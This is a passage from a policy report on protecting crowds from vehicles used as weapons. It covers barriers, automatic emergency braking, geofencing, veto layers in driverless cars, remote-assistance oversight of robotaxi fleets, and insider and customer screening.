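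NPSA reports that nine out of ten places where attackers used vehicles had no significant barriers. Most streets have no such barriers either, so this is weaker evidence for barriers than it sounds. To measure the effect of barriers, researchers would have to compare attacks at protected and unprotected places with similar crowds.

The benefit in accidents is easier to establish. CISA says that more than 100 vehicles a day crash into American shops and similar places, mostly by accident, and that these crashes injure more than 16,000 people a year. The daily figure is uncertain because the Storefront Safety Council, which supplied the data, recorded only 23,922 crashes in ten years, or fewer than seven a day. An audit suggested that the council may record only one in twelve crashes, which would bring the total to about 80 a day. Even the recorded crashes far outnumber deliberate attacks,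 so a well-placed bollard may justify its cost by protecting people from accidents alone.

The main objection is that attackers will go somewhere else. CISA describes a man who stole a van in 2019 and first planned to attack Dulles International Airport, near Washington. Barriers protected the crowds there from vehicles, but they moved the risk to people at a shopping and entertainment district in Maryland, which he chose instead. Police found the van there and arrested him before he could attack, thanks to a theft report from the van's original driver.

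A barrier that diverts an attack can still save lives if the second place is less crowded, since attacks at public gatherings and on pedestrianised streets have been much deadlier than attacks elsewhere. Drivers who lose their temper are less likely to look for another target than those who plan an attack. A city gains least when it protects one famous street and leaves a similar crowd nearby exposed, so it should assess its busiest places together.

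### Barriers against automated machines

A barrier stops a hijacked car in the same way as a car with an attacker at the wheel. Its performance depends on the car's mass, speed and angle of impact, and crash tests already use vehicles without a human driver. CISA advises choosing measures that work against both driven and driverless vehicles, and APTA now includes fully autonomous vehicles among the threats that transit agencies may plan for. Software can also keep a car out of a mapped area, but only while the car follows the software's restrictions.

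Checkpoints need more adjustment. CISA's list of precautions includes questioning drivers, which is impossible when a car arrives empty. A site that admits driverless deliveries needs another way to confirm that a trip is genuine, such as checking with the operator before the vehicle arrives.

Unlike fixed bollards, powered barriers also have computer controls that an insider or intruder could misuse. NPSA lists both dangers, but the ISO crash test doesn't cover them, so a city that buys powered barriers should ask for a separate security assessment of the controls.

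Bollards do little to stop small robots. NPSA and NaCTSO set a maximum gap of 1.2 metres, which blocks cars but leaves room for wheelchairs and pushchairs. A small delivery robot or a humanoid can pass through the same gap, and a drone can fly over the bollards. Closing the gaps would also block pedestrians, including people with wheelchairs and pushchairs.

Small robots carry far less kinetic energy than cars. A 50 kg robot moving at 6 km/h has about 70 joules, compared with 25,000 for the pickup truck at 16 km/h. But a robot with powerful arms can hurt someone without moving from its place, so the limits on its force and speed have to be built into the machine.

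## Braking, speed limits and no-go zones built into the vehicle

Limits built into a vehicle work wherever it goes, while street barriers protect only the places that have them. Built-in limits can also apply to everyone who controls the vehicle, including an owner, a thief, an employee or an intruder. The main limits are speed caps, geofencing (software that restricts a vehicle's access or speed inside a mapped area) and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. In cars with a driver, the driver can usually override these limits. A driverless car has less need for an override, so its maker can build stricter limits.

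### From detection to braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) relies mostly on radar, cameras or ultrasonic sensors. Software uses their signals to estimate how far away an object is and how quickly the gap is closing. If it predicts a collision, the system usually warns the driver, then brakes if the driver doesn't react in time.

Whether the car stops before it reaches a person depends heavily on its speed:

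d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here d is the stopping distance in metres, v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay in seconds between detection and braking, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The table assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance before the brakes act | Distance while braking | Total, rounded |
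|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.8 m | 0.6 m | 1 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.7 m | 2.2 m | 4 m |
| 40 km/h | 3.3 m | 8.8 m | 12 m |
| 60 km/h | 5.0 m | 19.8 m | 25 m |

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the car travels 11.1 × 0.3 = 3.3 metres before the brakes act and 11.1² ÷ 14 = 8.8 metres while braking. Halving the speed cuts the total by about two thirds.

If the sensors first detect a person six metres ahead, a car travelling at 20 km/h stops with about two metres to spare. At 40 km/h, the car has less than three metres left when the brakes begin to act, and it hits the person at about 33 km/h. Automatic emergency braking therefore protects people much better when the vehicle is moving slowly.

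A system that braked earlier would often do so when the driver was about to steer around the obstacle. *Lkw-Notbremsassistenzsysteme*, a study of truck systems by Seiniger, Heinl and colleagues for Germany's federal highway research institute, considers automatic braking justified at the latest when the driver can no longer steer clear. The time needed to swerve around a narrow obstacle changes little with speed, but the time needed to brake increases with it. On the assumptions in the table, a car has to detect a person 1.1 seconds before impact at 40 km/h and 1.7 seconds before at 72 km/h. A system that waits until swerving is impossible may therefore stop a slow vehicle in time but only soften the impact of a fast one.

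### Why drivers can override the brakes

After attacks on Christmas markets and other crowds, a petition asked the German parliament to require new cars to recognise people, stop automatically and stay immobilised for an hour. Parliament rejected the petition on 27 November 2025, partly because the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have full control of their vehicles at all times (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025). Approved AEB systems must therefore let the driver override them. A driver may need to cancel an unnecessary emergency stop or avoid stopping on a level crossing.

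The parliament also found that current systems cannot tell with certainty whether a car is about to hit a person or an object. Detecting a collision afterwards is unreliable too, because crash recorders often depend on the airbags going off, which may not happen when a car hits a pedestrian. The parliament concluded that existing systems were unsuitable for preventing deliberate collisions.

That conclusion is right if the aim is a guarantee, but a brake that can be overridden still works when the driver doesn't override it. Better sensors would reduce the detection problem, though a car would still need a way to get off a level crossing. A maker could provide one without a full override by letting the car drive away from people but not into them.

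### What stopped the truck in Berlin

The best-known case of AEB in an attack is the Berlin Christmas market attack of 19 December 2016. Nine days later, DW's *Automatic brakes stopped Berlin truck* (2016) summarised an investigation by the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcasters NDR and WDR, which reported that the truck's automatic brakes had engaged after sensing a collision and stopped it after 70 to 80 metres. The European Union adopted its 2012 rule on emergency braking for new trucks to reduce rear-end collisions, so the case does not show that the system recognised people. Global News noted that the driver could have overridden the brakes.

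According to IBTimes UK's *Automatic braking system may have saved lives during Berlin Christmas market attack*, forensic analysis found that the attacker had shot the truck's regular driver, Lukasz Urban, several hours before the ramming and that Urban was probably unconscious. Earlier reports had speculated that Urban fought the attacker for control. A government spokesperson told Süddeutsche Zeitung that the automatic braking system had saved lives.

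Later official accounts support parts of this explanation. According to a briefing to the interior committee of Berlin's state parliament, the truck entered the market at about 49 km/h and stopped after 60 to 80 metres. Those figures imply an average deceleration of only 1.2 to 1.5 m/s². At 7 m/s², the truck would have stopped about 17 metres after the system detected a collision, and even a heavily loaded truck braking less sharply would have stopped in less than 60 metres. Full braking therefore probably began well inside the market, or the attacker was still pressing the accelerator while the brakes were applied. Hitting the stalls may also have slowed the truck.

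The federal parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag (2021), instead asked its inquiry to examine the actions of government agencies. HWR Berlin's *Untersuchungsausschuss zum Breitscheidplatz-Attentat* (2021) also describes the inquiry's 1,873-page final report as an examination of those actions. Matzdorf's (2021) forensic report for the inquiry, *Summarische Betrachtung aus kriminalistischer und kriminaltechnischer Perspektive zum Anschlag auf dem Breitscheidplatz*, concentrated on DNA and fingerprints, especially in the truck's cab.

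In *Der Anschlag am Berliner Breitscheidplatz*, an article about the inquiry's work, the member of parliament Volker Ullrich (2021) wrote that more people might have died if an automatic system had not stopped the truck. But he cited no technical evidence, and he also wrote that the system had steered the truck out of the market, which emergency brakes don't do. Automatic braking remains the most likely explanation for why the truck stopped, but a city or truck maker should not treat it as an official technical finding.

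### What American and European rules require

In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule requiring automatic emergency braking with pedestrian detection on new cars and light trucks. The system must brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h) and for vehicles at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). It must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

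The brakes must act at speeds up to 45 mph, but a car going that fast may still hit the person. The track tests, in which the car must not touch a pedestrian dummy at all, go up to 65 km/h (about 40 mph). The requirement applies only above 6.2 mph (10 km/h), according to Aftermarket News' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, so it does not cover a car that pushes into people at walking pace.

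Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones have another year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked a federal court to review the rule in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years. Harris and colleagues point out that the 2029 deadline stands unless the department adopts that change.

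Europe is further ahead, with AEB for forward driving required in all newly registered cars in the European Union since mid-2024 (Auto-Medienportal, 2025). The EU extended the requirement to pedestrians and cyclists in July 2024 for new models and in July 2026 for all new cars. The underlying United Nations regulation requires pedestrian braking to work between 20 and 60 km/h, tested with a dummy crossing the car's path at 5 km/h. The German motoring club ADAC wants automatic braking in reverse to become compulsory too, which would also matter for deliberate harm because a driver can reverse into a crowd.

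These rules leave two large gaps. The American rule covers vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it excludes trucks as heavy as the one used in the Nice attack. Neither the American nor the European tests include a driver who is trying to hit someone.

### Speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance uses cameras, maps or both to work out the local speed limit. If the driver exceeds the limit, the system warns them, makes the accelerator pedal push back, or reduces the car's power. The EU has required it in new models since July 2022 and in all new vehicles since July 2024. US federal rules have no equivalent requirement.

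European drivers can override the system or switch it off for a trip, so it mainly helps people who speed without noticing. Even if it worked perfectly, a car driving at the legal limit on an ordinary city street could still kill someone.

Europe has long required limiters that keep heavy trucks to about 90 km/h, which shows that the law can impose a speed cap the driver cannot lift. That cap is too high to protect a crowd, and lowering it where people gather is harder than setting one fixed limit.

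### Geofencing after the Stockholm attack

On 7 April 2017, a man hijacked a brewery truck during a delivery in central Stockholm. He drove it about 500 metres down Drottninggatan, a pedestrian shopping street, and killed five people. A speed limit built into the truck could have applied to him, whereas checks on people who rent or buy trucks would not have stopped him, because he stole it. A truck that covers 500 metres in 30 seconds at 60 km/h would need five minutes at 6 km/h, which would give most people time to get out of the way.

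After the attack, the Swedish Transport Administration worked with Stockholm, Gothenburg and the vehicle makers Volvo and Scania on geofencing trials. In these systems, an authority or operator draws zones on a digital map and sends it to the vehicle, which compares the map with its satellite position. When the vehicle enters a zone, it lowers its top speed or, if it is a hybrid, switches to electric power.

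The trials showed that buses and trucks could follow a zone's rules without any action by the driver. But the operators were willing participants, so the trials are weak evidence about whether the limits would hold against a hijacker. The trials also cannot show how many attacks geofencing would prevent, because such attacks are too rare for a small trial to measure.

A geofence depends on an accurate map. A pedestrian street may stay the same for years, but a Christmas market lasts a few weeks and a street party lasts an afternoon. Someone has to add each event to the map, send the update to every vehicle in time and remove the event afterwards, and emergency closures leave even less time for this.

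Positioning is the other weak point. Satellite positions are often off by several metres, and by more near tall buildings, so a truck on an ordinary road could slow down because its computer places it on an adjacent pedestrian street. The designer also has to decide whether to keep the speed cap when the signal is lost. Lifting it would remove the protection, but keeping it could leave a truck driving very slowly along a main road. An attacker could exploit either choice by sending false signals. A low speed cap applied by mistake is less disruptive than a complete ban, because the slowed vehicle can still clear the road.

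Coverage would also grow slowly, because a geofence has no effect on older vehicles without the equipment. A purely German scheme might also have missed the truck in Berlin, which had Polish plates. Cities can make faster progress with vehicles they buy or license, such as buses, refuse trucks and delivery fleets. Robotaxis are easier still, since they already drive only in areas their operators have mapped. But if the same software plans the route and enforces the no-go zone, an intruder who controls that software could remove the zone, so protecting against intruders requires a separate system to enforce it.

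### A separate system that can veto the planned path

An independent safety layer can check each path that a driverless car's planning software proposes before the car follows it. The layer uses its own computer, and preferably its own sensors, to work out where people and objects are and where they could move. If the car could not stop before entering that space, the layer rejects the path and applies the brakes.

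The formula for stopping distance can serve as the test. Rearranged, it gives the highest speed at which the car could still stop within a clear gap of d metres:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With the same delay and deceleration as before, a 12-metre gap allows about 40 km/h, a two-metre gap 13 km/h, and a half-metre gap less than 5 km/h. A real system would need larger gaps because people move. Someone walking toward the car at 1.5 m/s covers nearly three metres while the car stops from 40 km/h. The system would also have to allow for wet roads and worn brakes.

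The layer compares every path with the same physical limit, whether the path results from a rider's order, an employee's mistake or an intruder's command. This works only if every command to move must pass through the layer. If remote driving or a maintenance mode can bypass it, so can anyone who gains access to those functions.

Waymo's safety reports describe a backup collision-avoidance system that scans the road for people and objects the main system might miss. A regulator should ask how separate such a backup is from the main system. One failure or deception can affect both if they share sensors, and one stolen password may be enough to change both if they accept software updates through the same account. Makers can also restrict the backup to slowing and stopping the car, so an intruder who takes it over cannot use it to accelerate.

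A strict veto causes some unnecessary braking, which can lead to rear-end crashes and annoy passengers, so companies may be tempted to weaken or disable the system. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking, but that system was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's software did not brake for the pedestrian in time. A buyer should therefore confirm that the vehicle has a veto layer and that it is active in every driving mode.

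### What the robotaxi injury figures measure

The largest set of results for driverless cars comes from Waymo. Its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had six crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, 93% fewer than the 81 Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

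Waymo calculates the expected number from police crash reports and mileage data for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the figure for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the expected number would be about 55 and the reduction would still be 89%.

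Six crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it. A standard 95% range for a count of six runs from about 2 to 13. If the expected figure of 81 is right, the true reduction is probably between 84% and 97%.

The comparison has other limits. Waymo ran it, although it published the method in peer-reviewed journals and uses crash reports that outsiders can check. The human figures are not adjusted for time of day, and late-night driving is usually more dangerous. The cities have little snow, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the figures do not show how much safer a Waymo is than an attentive driver in a new car with AEB.

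None of these limits seems large enough to erase a 93% difference. The figures are good evidence that a Waymo is much less likely than an average human driver to injure a pedestrian by accident.

The figures provide very little evidence about deliberate misuse. A robotaxi's ordinary mileage includes few, if any, attempts to make it hit someone, and even a hostile rider can normally enter only a destination. The cars were also working as their makers intended. An intruder may never have taken over the planning software in those 220 million miles, so the figures can't show what the collision-avoidance layer would do if one did.

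To test the layer against misuse, the maker can feed it deliberately unsafe paths in simulation, and then on a closed track with dummies, and count how often the car stops. If the car stops in every one of 300 independent trials, the failure rate in those conditions is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. The trials should concentrate on difficult conditions, such as darkness, rain and partly hidden people. Someone other than the layer's designers should choose the trials.

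### A vehicle surrounded by a hostile crowd

The hardest case for a strict veto is a driverless car with a frightened passenger inside and an angry crowd around it. With no gap between the car and the people in front, the highest speed the formula allows is zero, so the car cannot move even if someone is breaking the windows.

A human driver in the same position might push slowly through the crowd, and a court might accept that as self-defence. A robotaxi passenger doesn't have that last resort. Two strangers can also exploit the car's caution to trap it, with one standing in front and the other behind. The harassed Waymo passengers The Autopian wrote about had this problem. Passengers can reasonably ask why a machine should put their attackers' safety before theirs.

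An emergency button could let the car push forward, but the car could not determine whether the person pressing it was in danger, mistaken or angry. Someone hemmed in by an angry crowd, as the minivan driver in Liverpool was, may be least able to judge what force is justified, and the people directly in front may be bystanders trapped by the crowd behind them. Even at walking pace, a two-tonne car can knock a person down and run over them.

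Giving the button to the operator's staff instead would prevent the angry passenger from using it. But a remote employee sees the scene only through cameras, and someone who hacked the company's network might be able to use the button on many cars at once.

No passenger, owner, remote employee or other user should be able to make a driverless vehicle push into people. An override would add some risk for every crowd near a car that had it, and would help only in the rare attacks where pushing forward was both necessary and safe enough to justify. That judgement could change if violent attacks on occupied robotaxis became common and operators found a reliable way to confirm them, but neither condition seems to hold at present.

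The car can still help its passenger by keeping the doors locked from outside while letting the passenger open them from inside, sounding the horn, and connecting the passenger to staff who can call the police. It can also leave by any clear route, including in reverse. If people step back, the car can creep into the space, as long as it stops again when someone moves closer. Operators can also route cars away from disorder before they get stuck.

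The same rule would be harder to apply to a private car with a steering wheel and pedals. The Vienna Convention requires drivers to have control, which is an obstacle in the countries that follow it, and the American braking rule does not apply at walking pace. For now, protection against a driver who pushes into a crowd depends on the driver's restraint and on barriers in the street.

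## Deciding who may give a vehicle orders

Limits built into a driverless vehicle apply to everyone, but the operator must still decide who may give the vehicle instructions and which instructions it must obey. A passenger's choice of destination is a request, which the vehicle carries out only as far as its own checks allow. Advice is information or a suggested path that the driving software can reject. A command compels the vehicle to act. Commands to move are the most dangerous because the vehicle may follow them even when its own software would have produced a different action. Commands to stop are much safer, although a stopped vehicle can still block an ambulance.

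The table shows a cautious way to divide these powers.

| Person | Should be able to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Request a destination, ask the car to pull over, get out once it stops | Choose the car's path or raise its speed |
| Owner | Decide who may use the car and when | Switch off collision avoidance |
| Remote assistant | Answer the car's questions, suggest a path | Steer, accelerate or overrule the car's refusal |
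| Remote driver | Move a stopped vehicle at very low speed, with collision avoidance on | Connect to a vehicle that has not asked for help |
| Fleet manager | Assign trips, close areas, take vehicles out of service | Drive vehicles or change their software |
| Software engineer | Write and test changes | Release a change alone |
| Police officer | Stop a vehicle, have it moved, drive it by hand at the scene | Control it from a distance |

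An owner's powers should end when the car is sold, so the maker needs a reliable way to cancel the old account.

Police need to be able to move an automated vehicle as well as stop it. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo making a U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. According to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), an officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in and drove it away in under three minutes. An operator that allows this has to be sure the person asking is a police officer. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes Representative Kevin Mullin's bill, which would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency work. Those standards could include a common way to identify officers.

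### What remote assistants can do

When a driverless car encounters a situation its software can't handle, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request for help to a person elsewhere. The public knew little about these people until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In the letter to Waymo, Markey (2026) warned that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas support centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles".

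How much harm an employee or outsider could do through the centre depends on what its staff can make a vehicle do. Six of the seven companies replied that their staff assist the vehicles remotely but do not drive them. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor an outsider can control them that way. This is a strict form of least privilege, the principle that each person should have only the powers their job requires.

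Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, half of them in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Its fleet then had about 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. The fleet has also grown since February, so Waymo may well need more assistants now.

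When a car sends a question, Waymo's system passes it to an available assistant with the right certification. Assistants don't monitor particular cars. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The car continues to make its own driving decisions while it waits, and it usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. It can also reject a path that an assistant suggests, and Waymo told Markey that it checks this ability in every software release.

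This arrangement limits what a malicious assistant could do, because assistants have to wait for a request and the car still checks their suggestions. But, as Markey wrote, advice and direct control can be hard to tell apart. At May Mobility, assistants can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, which gives them real power even though the vehicle makes the final check.

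Waymo also has one tool that can make a car move. Its Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) for a short distance, at fixed steering angles. The tool is meant to move the car out of a lane and onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported in February that nobody had used it outside training. Waymo has less need for it at present because the company temporarily restricted its freeway service in November, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

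The low speed and fixed steering make the tool much less dangerous than general remote driving. Waymo did not tell Markey whether collision avoidance stays active while the tool is in use. A regulator should ask whether it does, and whether the car itself enforces the 2 mph limit. If only the employee's software enforces the limit, an intruder could get around it.

### Would a car ignore dangerous advice?

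All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". But his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), argues that a case in Austin casts doubt on these assurances.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives the preliminary facts of a Waymo incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out while it picked up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also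 passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's staff asked whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the case is not evidence against Waymo's overseas centres. A slow connection seems an unlikely explanation, because the car and the bus were both standing still.

A more likely problem is that the car had no good way to check the answer. It asked because its own software was unsure about the signals. A car can reject a path that leads into a person its sensors detect, but it can't reliably reject a false answer to a question it couldn't settle itself. Missy Cummings has described a similar case, in which a Waymo assistant told a car to turn left because the light looked yellow on the video, when the real light had already turned red.

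The companies' assurance was therefore too broad, because bad advice can lead a car to break a traffic law and put people at risk. But neither case shows that an assistant could make a car drive into someone it had detected, and preventing that is the more important protection against directed harm.

When a wrong answer could be dangerous, the car could consult two assistants and stay put unless both say it is safe to go. If each was wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 times. The real improvement would be smaller, because both would see the same unclear video. The second opinion would also protect against a single malicious assistant, but the car would wait longer.

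The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Remote assistance may be only part of the problem. Waymo had already recalled the software in 3,067 cars in December 2025 over problems with school buses, and *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Talk1370, 2026) reports that another of its cars passed an Austin bus on 25 March.

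All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the figures are trade secrets, and that a raw count of requests would reveal little because the car resolves most of them itself. The second objection doesn't apply to a count of the times an assistant's input changed a vehicle's path. A regulator needs that count, in confidence if necessary, to recognise when an employee or a centre is acting unusually. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate, and Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that a bill on remote staff would follow.

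### Remote driving and the effect of delay

Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to tell Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely. Tesla described this as a last resort, for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The car has to be stationary when the remote driver takes over, and the top speed is 10 mph (16 km/h). The system also checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands.

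Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median delay of 150 milliseconds each way for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. With a 250-millisecond delay, a remote driver would see a car moving at 40 km/h about 2.8 metres behind its true position.

The braking command also takes time to travel back. The table assumes a delay of 250 ms in each direction, one second for the remote driver to react, and hard braking at 7 m/s².

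| Speed | Distance travelled in 250 ms | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km/h (2 mph) | 0.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 16 km/h (10 mph) | 1.1 m | 8 m |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 2.8 m | 25 m |

With the 0.3-second delay assumed earlier, an automatic brake inside the car would stop the car from 40 km/h in 12 metres, about half the distance. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a 0.3-second delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office knew of no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

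A low speed limit makes delay less dangerous, but it does not prevent crashes. Tesla has reported three crashes with a remote driver in control. In July 2025 a remote driver in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade in the same city. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. ArenaEV gives the speeds as 8 and 9 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the third crash, in May 2026, when a car being helped out of a dead-end road went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump.

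Nothing suggests that any of these remote drivers meant harm, but the crashes show that Tesla's restrictions did not always stop a car from hitting a fixed object. A city should ask Tesla to demonstrate that the car brakes for a pedestrian during remote driving, whatever command it receives. Unlike delay, automatic braking could stop a remote driver who wanted to hit someone.

### Rules on remote drivers and assistants

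The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the British government on law reform, recommended in February 2023 that Britain ban remote driving from abroad until it has suitable international agreements. The police would struggle to investigate or prosecute a driver in another country. Within Britain, the Commission recommended that companies get special permission for remote driving if nobody is in the vehicle and the driver can't see it directly. It also advised that remote drivers not be liable for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

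Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, under a five-year trial. A company needs approval for its vehicles and for the area where they will operate. The law treats the remote driver as the driver of the vehicle.

A separate German law of 2021 covers vehicles that drive themselves under a "technical supervisor", who can approve manoeuvres remotely. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people and stop safely instead. The seven American companies told Markey that their vehicles already do roughly this. A legal duty is stronger than a company's assurance because a regulator can demand proof before the vehicle goes on the road.

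The United States has no comparable federal rule. When Markey wrote to the companies, Florida was the only state that required remote staff to be in the country. A House bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require this nationally for remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers of commercial vehicles. The drivers and assistants would also need a commercial licence, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), and time spent monitoring a vehicle would count toward legal limits on driving hours (Holland & Knight, 2026). The bill passed its committee by 62 votes to 2, according to the Office of Congressman Fong. It is aimed mainly at trucks and buses, so it probably would not apply to Waymo's cars.

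Keeping staff in the country makes it easier to check their backgrounds and prosecute them. This is a strong reason to require it for remote drivers, who can move a vehicle directly, but a weaker one for assistants whose advice the vehicle can reject. For either role, a location rule does not stop a malicious employee who works inside the country.

### Employees who mean harm

In 2010 Wired reported that a man laid off by a car dealership in Austin had remotely disabled more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. The dealership had installed the remote system to deal with customers who missed payments. It had cancelled the man's own account, but he got in with a former colleague's login. The damage was limited because the system could not drive the cars.

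Companies try to keep dangerous people out of these jobs through background checks. Waymo checks criminal and driving records, and randomly tests 45% of its assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months. May Mobility's managers also assess each assistant before every shift. These checks can find a past conviction or a drinking problem, but they are unlikely to detect someone with a clean record who has decided to hurt people. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot with a valid licence deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing the 149 other people on board.

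Identity checks establish which employee is using the system. Waymo and Tesla require a physical security device as well as a password, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Waymo also limits each account to the functions its holder has trained for, and the holder can't change those permissions. Tesla staff can connect only to cars that the software has assigned to them, so a malicious employee could not simply pick out a car in a crowded street.

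Restricting access can also remove a safeguard. Motional's assistants can't see or hear inside the cabin, which protects passengers' privacy but would keep the assistants from noticing armed riders like those in San Francisco. An operator could let only a small response team use the cabin cameras and record the reason for each use.

Two-person approval suits actions that are both dangerous and rare, such as starting remote driving, removing a no-go zone and releasing new driving software. It matters most for software because one change can reach every vehicle in the fleet. The release system should enforce the rule, since a written policy won't stop an engineer who intends to break it. None of the seven companies mentioned such a rule in their letters to Markey, although Motional said it separates duties.

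The two-person rule has drawbacks. After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, but they later let airlines decide. Requiring a second person's approval slows urgent work, and that person may get into the habit of agreeing. Stopping a vehicle should therefore never need a second person's approval. For remote driving, the second person should see the same video as the driver and be able to end the session.

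Logging helps investigators find out who did what, and it may deter employees who expect to be caught. When an assistant opens the software, Aurora starts a recording linked to that person. May Mobility records its assistants' screens for the whole shift. An operator should store such records where the people recorded can't alter or delete them. Records alone don't stop an attack, so the system should also raise an alarm immediately if someone tries to connect to a vehicle that hasn't sent a request for help.

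Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at a centre and confirmed that the programme met industry guidelines and did not amount to remote driving. A future audit could test insider risk more directly by having someone play a malicious remote assistant to a car on a closed track and counting how often the car rejects unsafe suggestions.

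### What checks on customers can show

Rental companies came under pressure to vet customers after the vehicle attacks of 2017. That year the US Transportation Security Administration advised truck-rental firms on suspicious behaviour to look for. In Britain, the government and the rental industry drew up a voluntary Rental Vehicle Security Scheme. Its members name a security contact, share information with the police, refuse full payment in cash and train staff to report suspicious customers.

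Such checks can have some effect. Before the London Bridge attack of June 2017, one of the attackers tried to hire a 7.5-tonne truck but did not provide payment details, and he hired a smaller van instead. The payment requirement may have made the attack less deadly, but it did not prevent it.

Rental companies check who customers are, whether they can drive and how they will pay, but these checks reveal little about what a customer plans to do. Even a relevant conviction may not prevent a rental, as the Berlin attack of July 2026 showed. And most ramming attackers have used their own car or a relative's, so no rental company checked them.

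Peer-to-peer rental, in which private owners hire out their cars through an app, weakens the checks further. The New Orleans attacker rented his truck through Turo, which said he had no criminal record that would have marked him as a threat. Owners and renters often never meet, so no trained employee can notice strange behaviour. The company running the app can still verify a licence and a payment card, and it can see a customer's bookings with several owners.

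A robotaxi company's account records show who ordered a car, but not necessarily who got into it, since people order rides for friends and relatives. The records are also poor evidence of intent, because someone who means harm might request the same ride to a stadium as a fan going to a match that night.

Software meant to identify dangerous riders would also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand Waymo rides in California, it would produce about 51 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The police could not investigate them all, and many innocent people would lose access to transport or come under suspicion.

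Robotaxi companies have less need to screen their customers than rental companies do, because a rider does not control the vehicle. But if the robotaxi has a steering wheel and pedals that work for passengers, a rider could take control. A company with such cars should keep the controls locked during rides and unlock them only for staff and emergency workers whose identity it has confirmed.

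## Keeping intruders out of vehicles and robots

An operator's rules about who may give a vehicle orders are useless if an outsider can bypass them. Security researchers have hijacked cars and robots, usually ones they owned or had permission to test, and their results are the best public evidence of how well these machines resist intruders. Spoofing, which involves no break-in, needs different defences.

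### What researchers have done to cars

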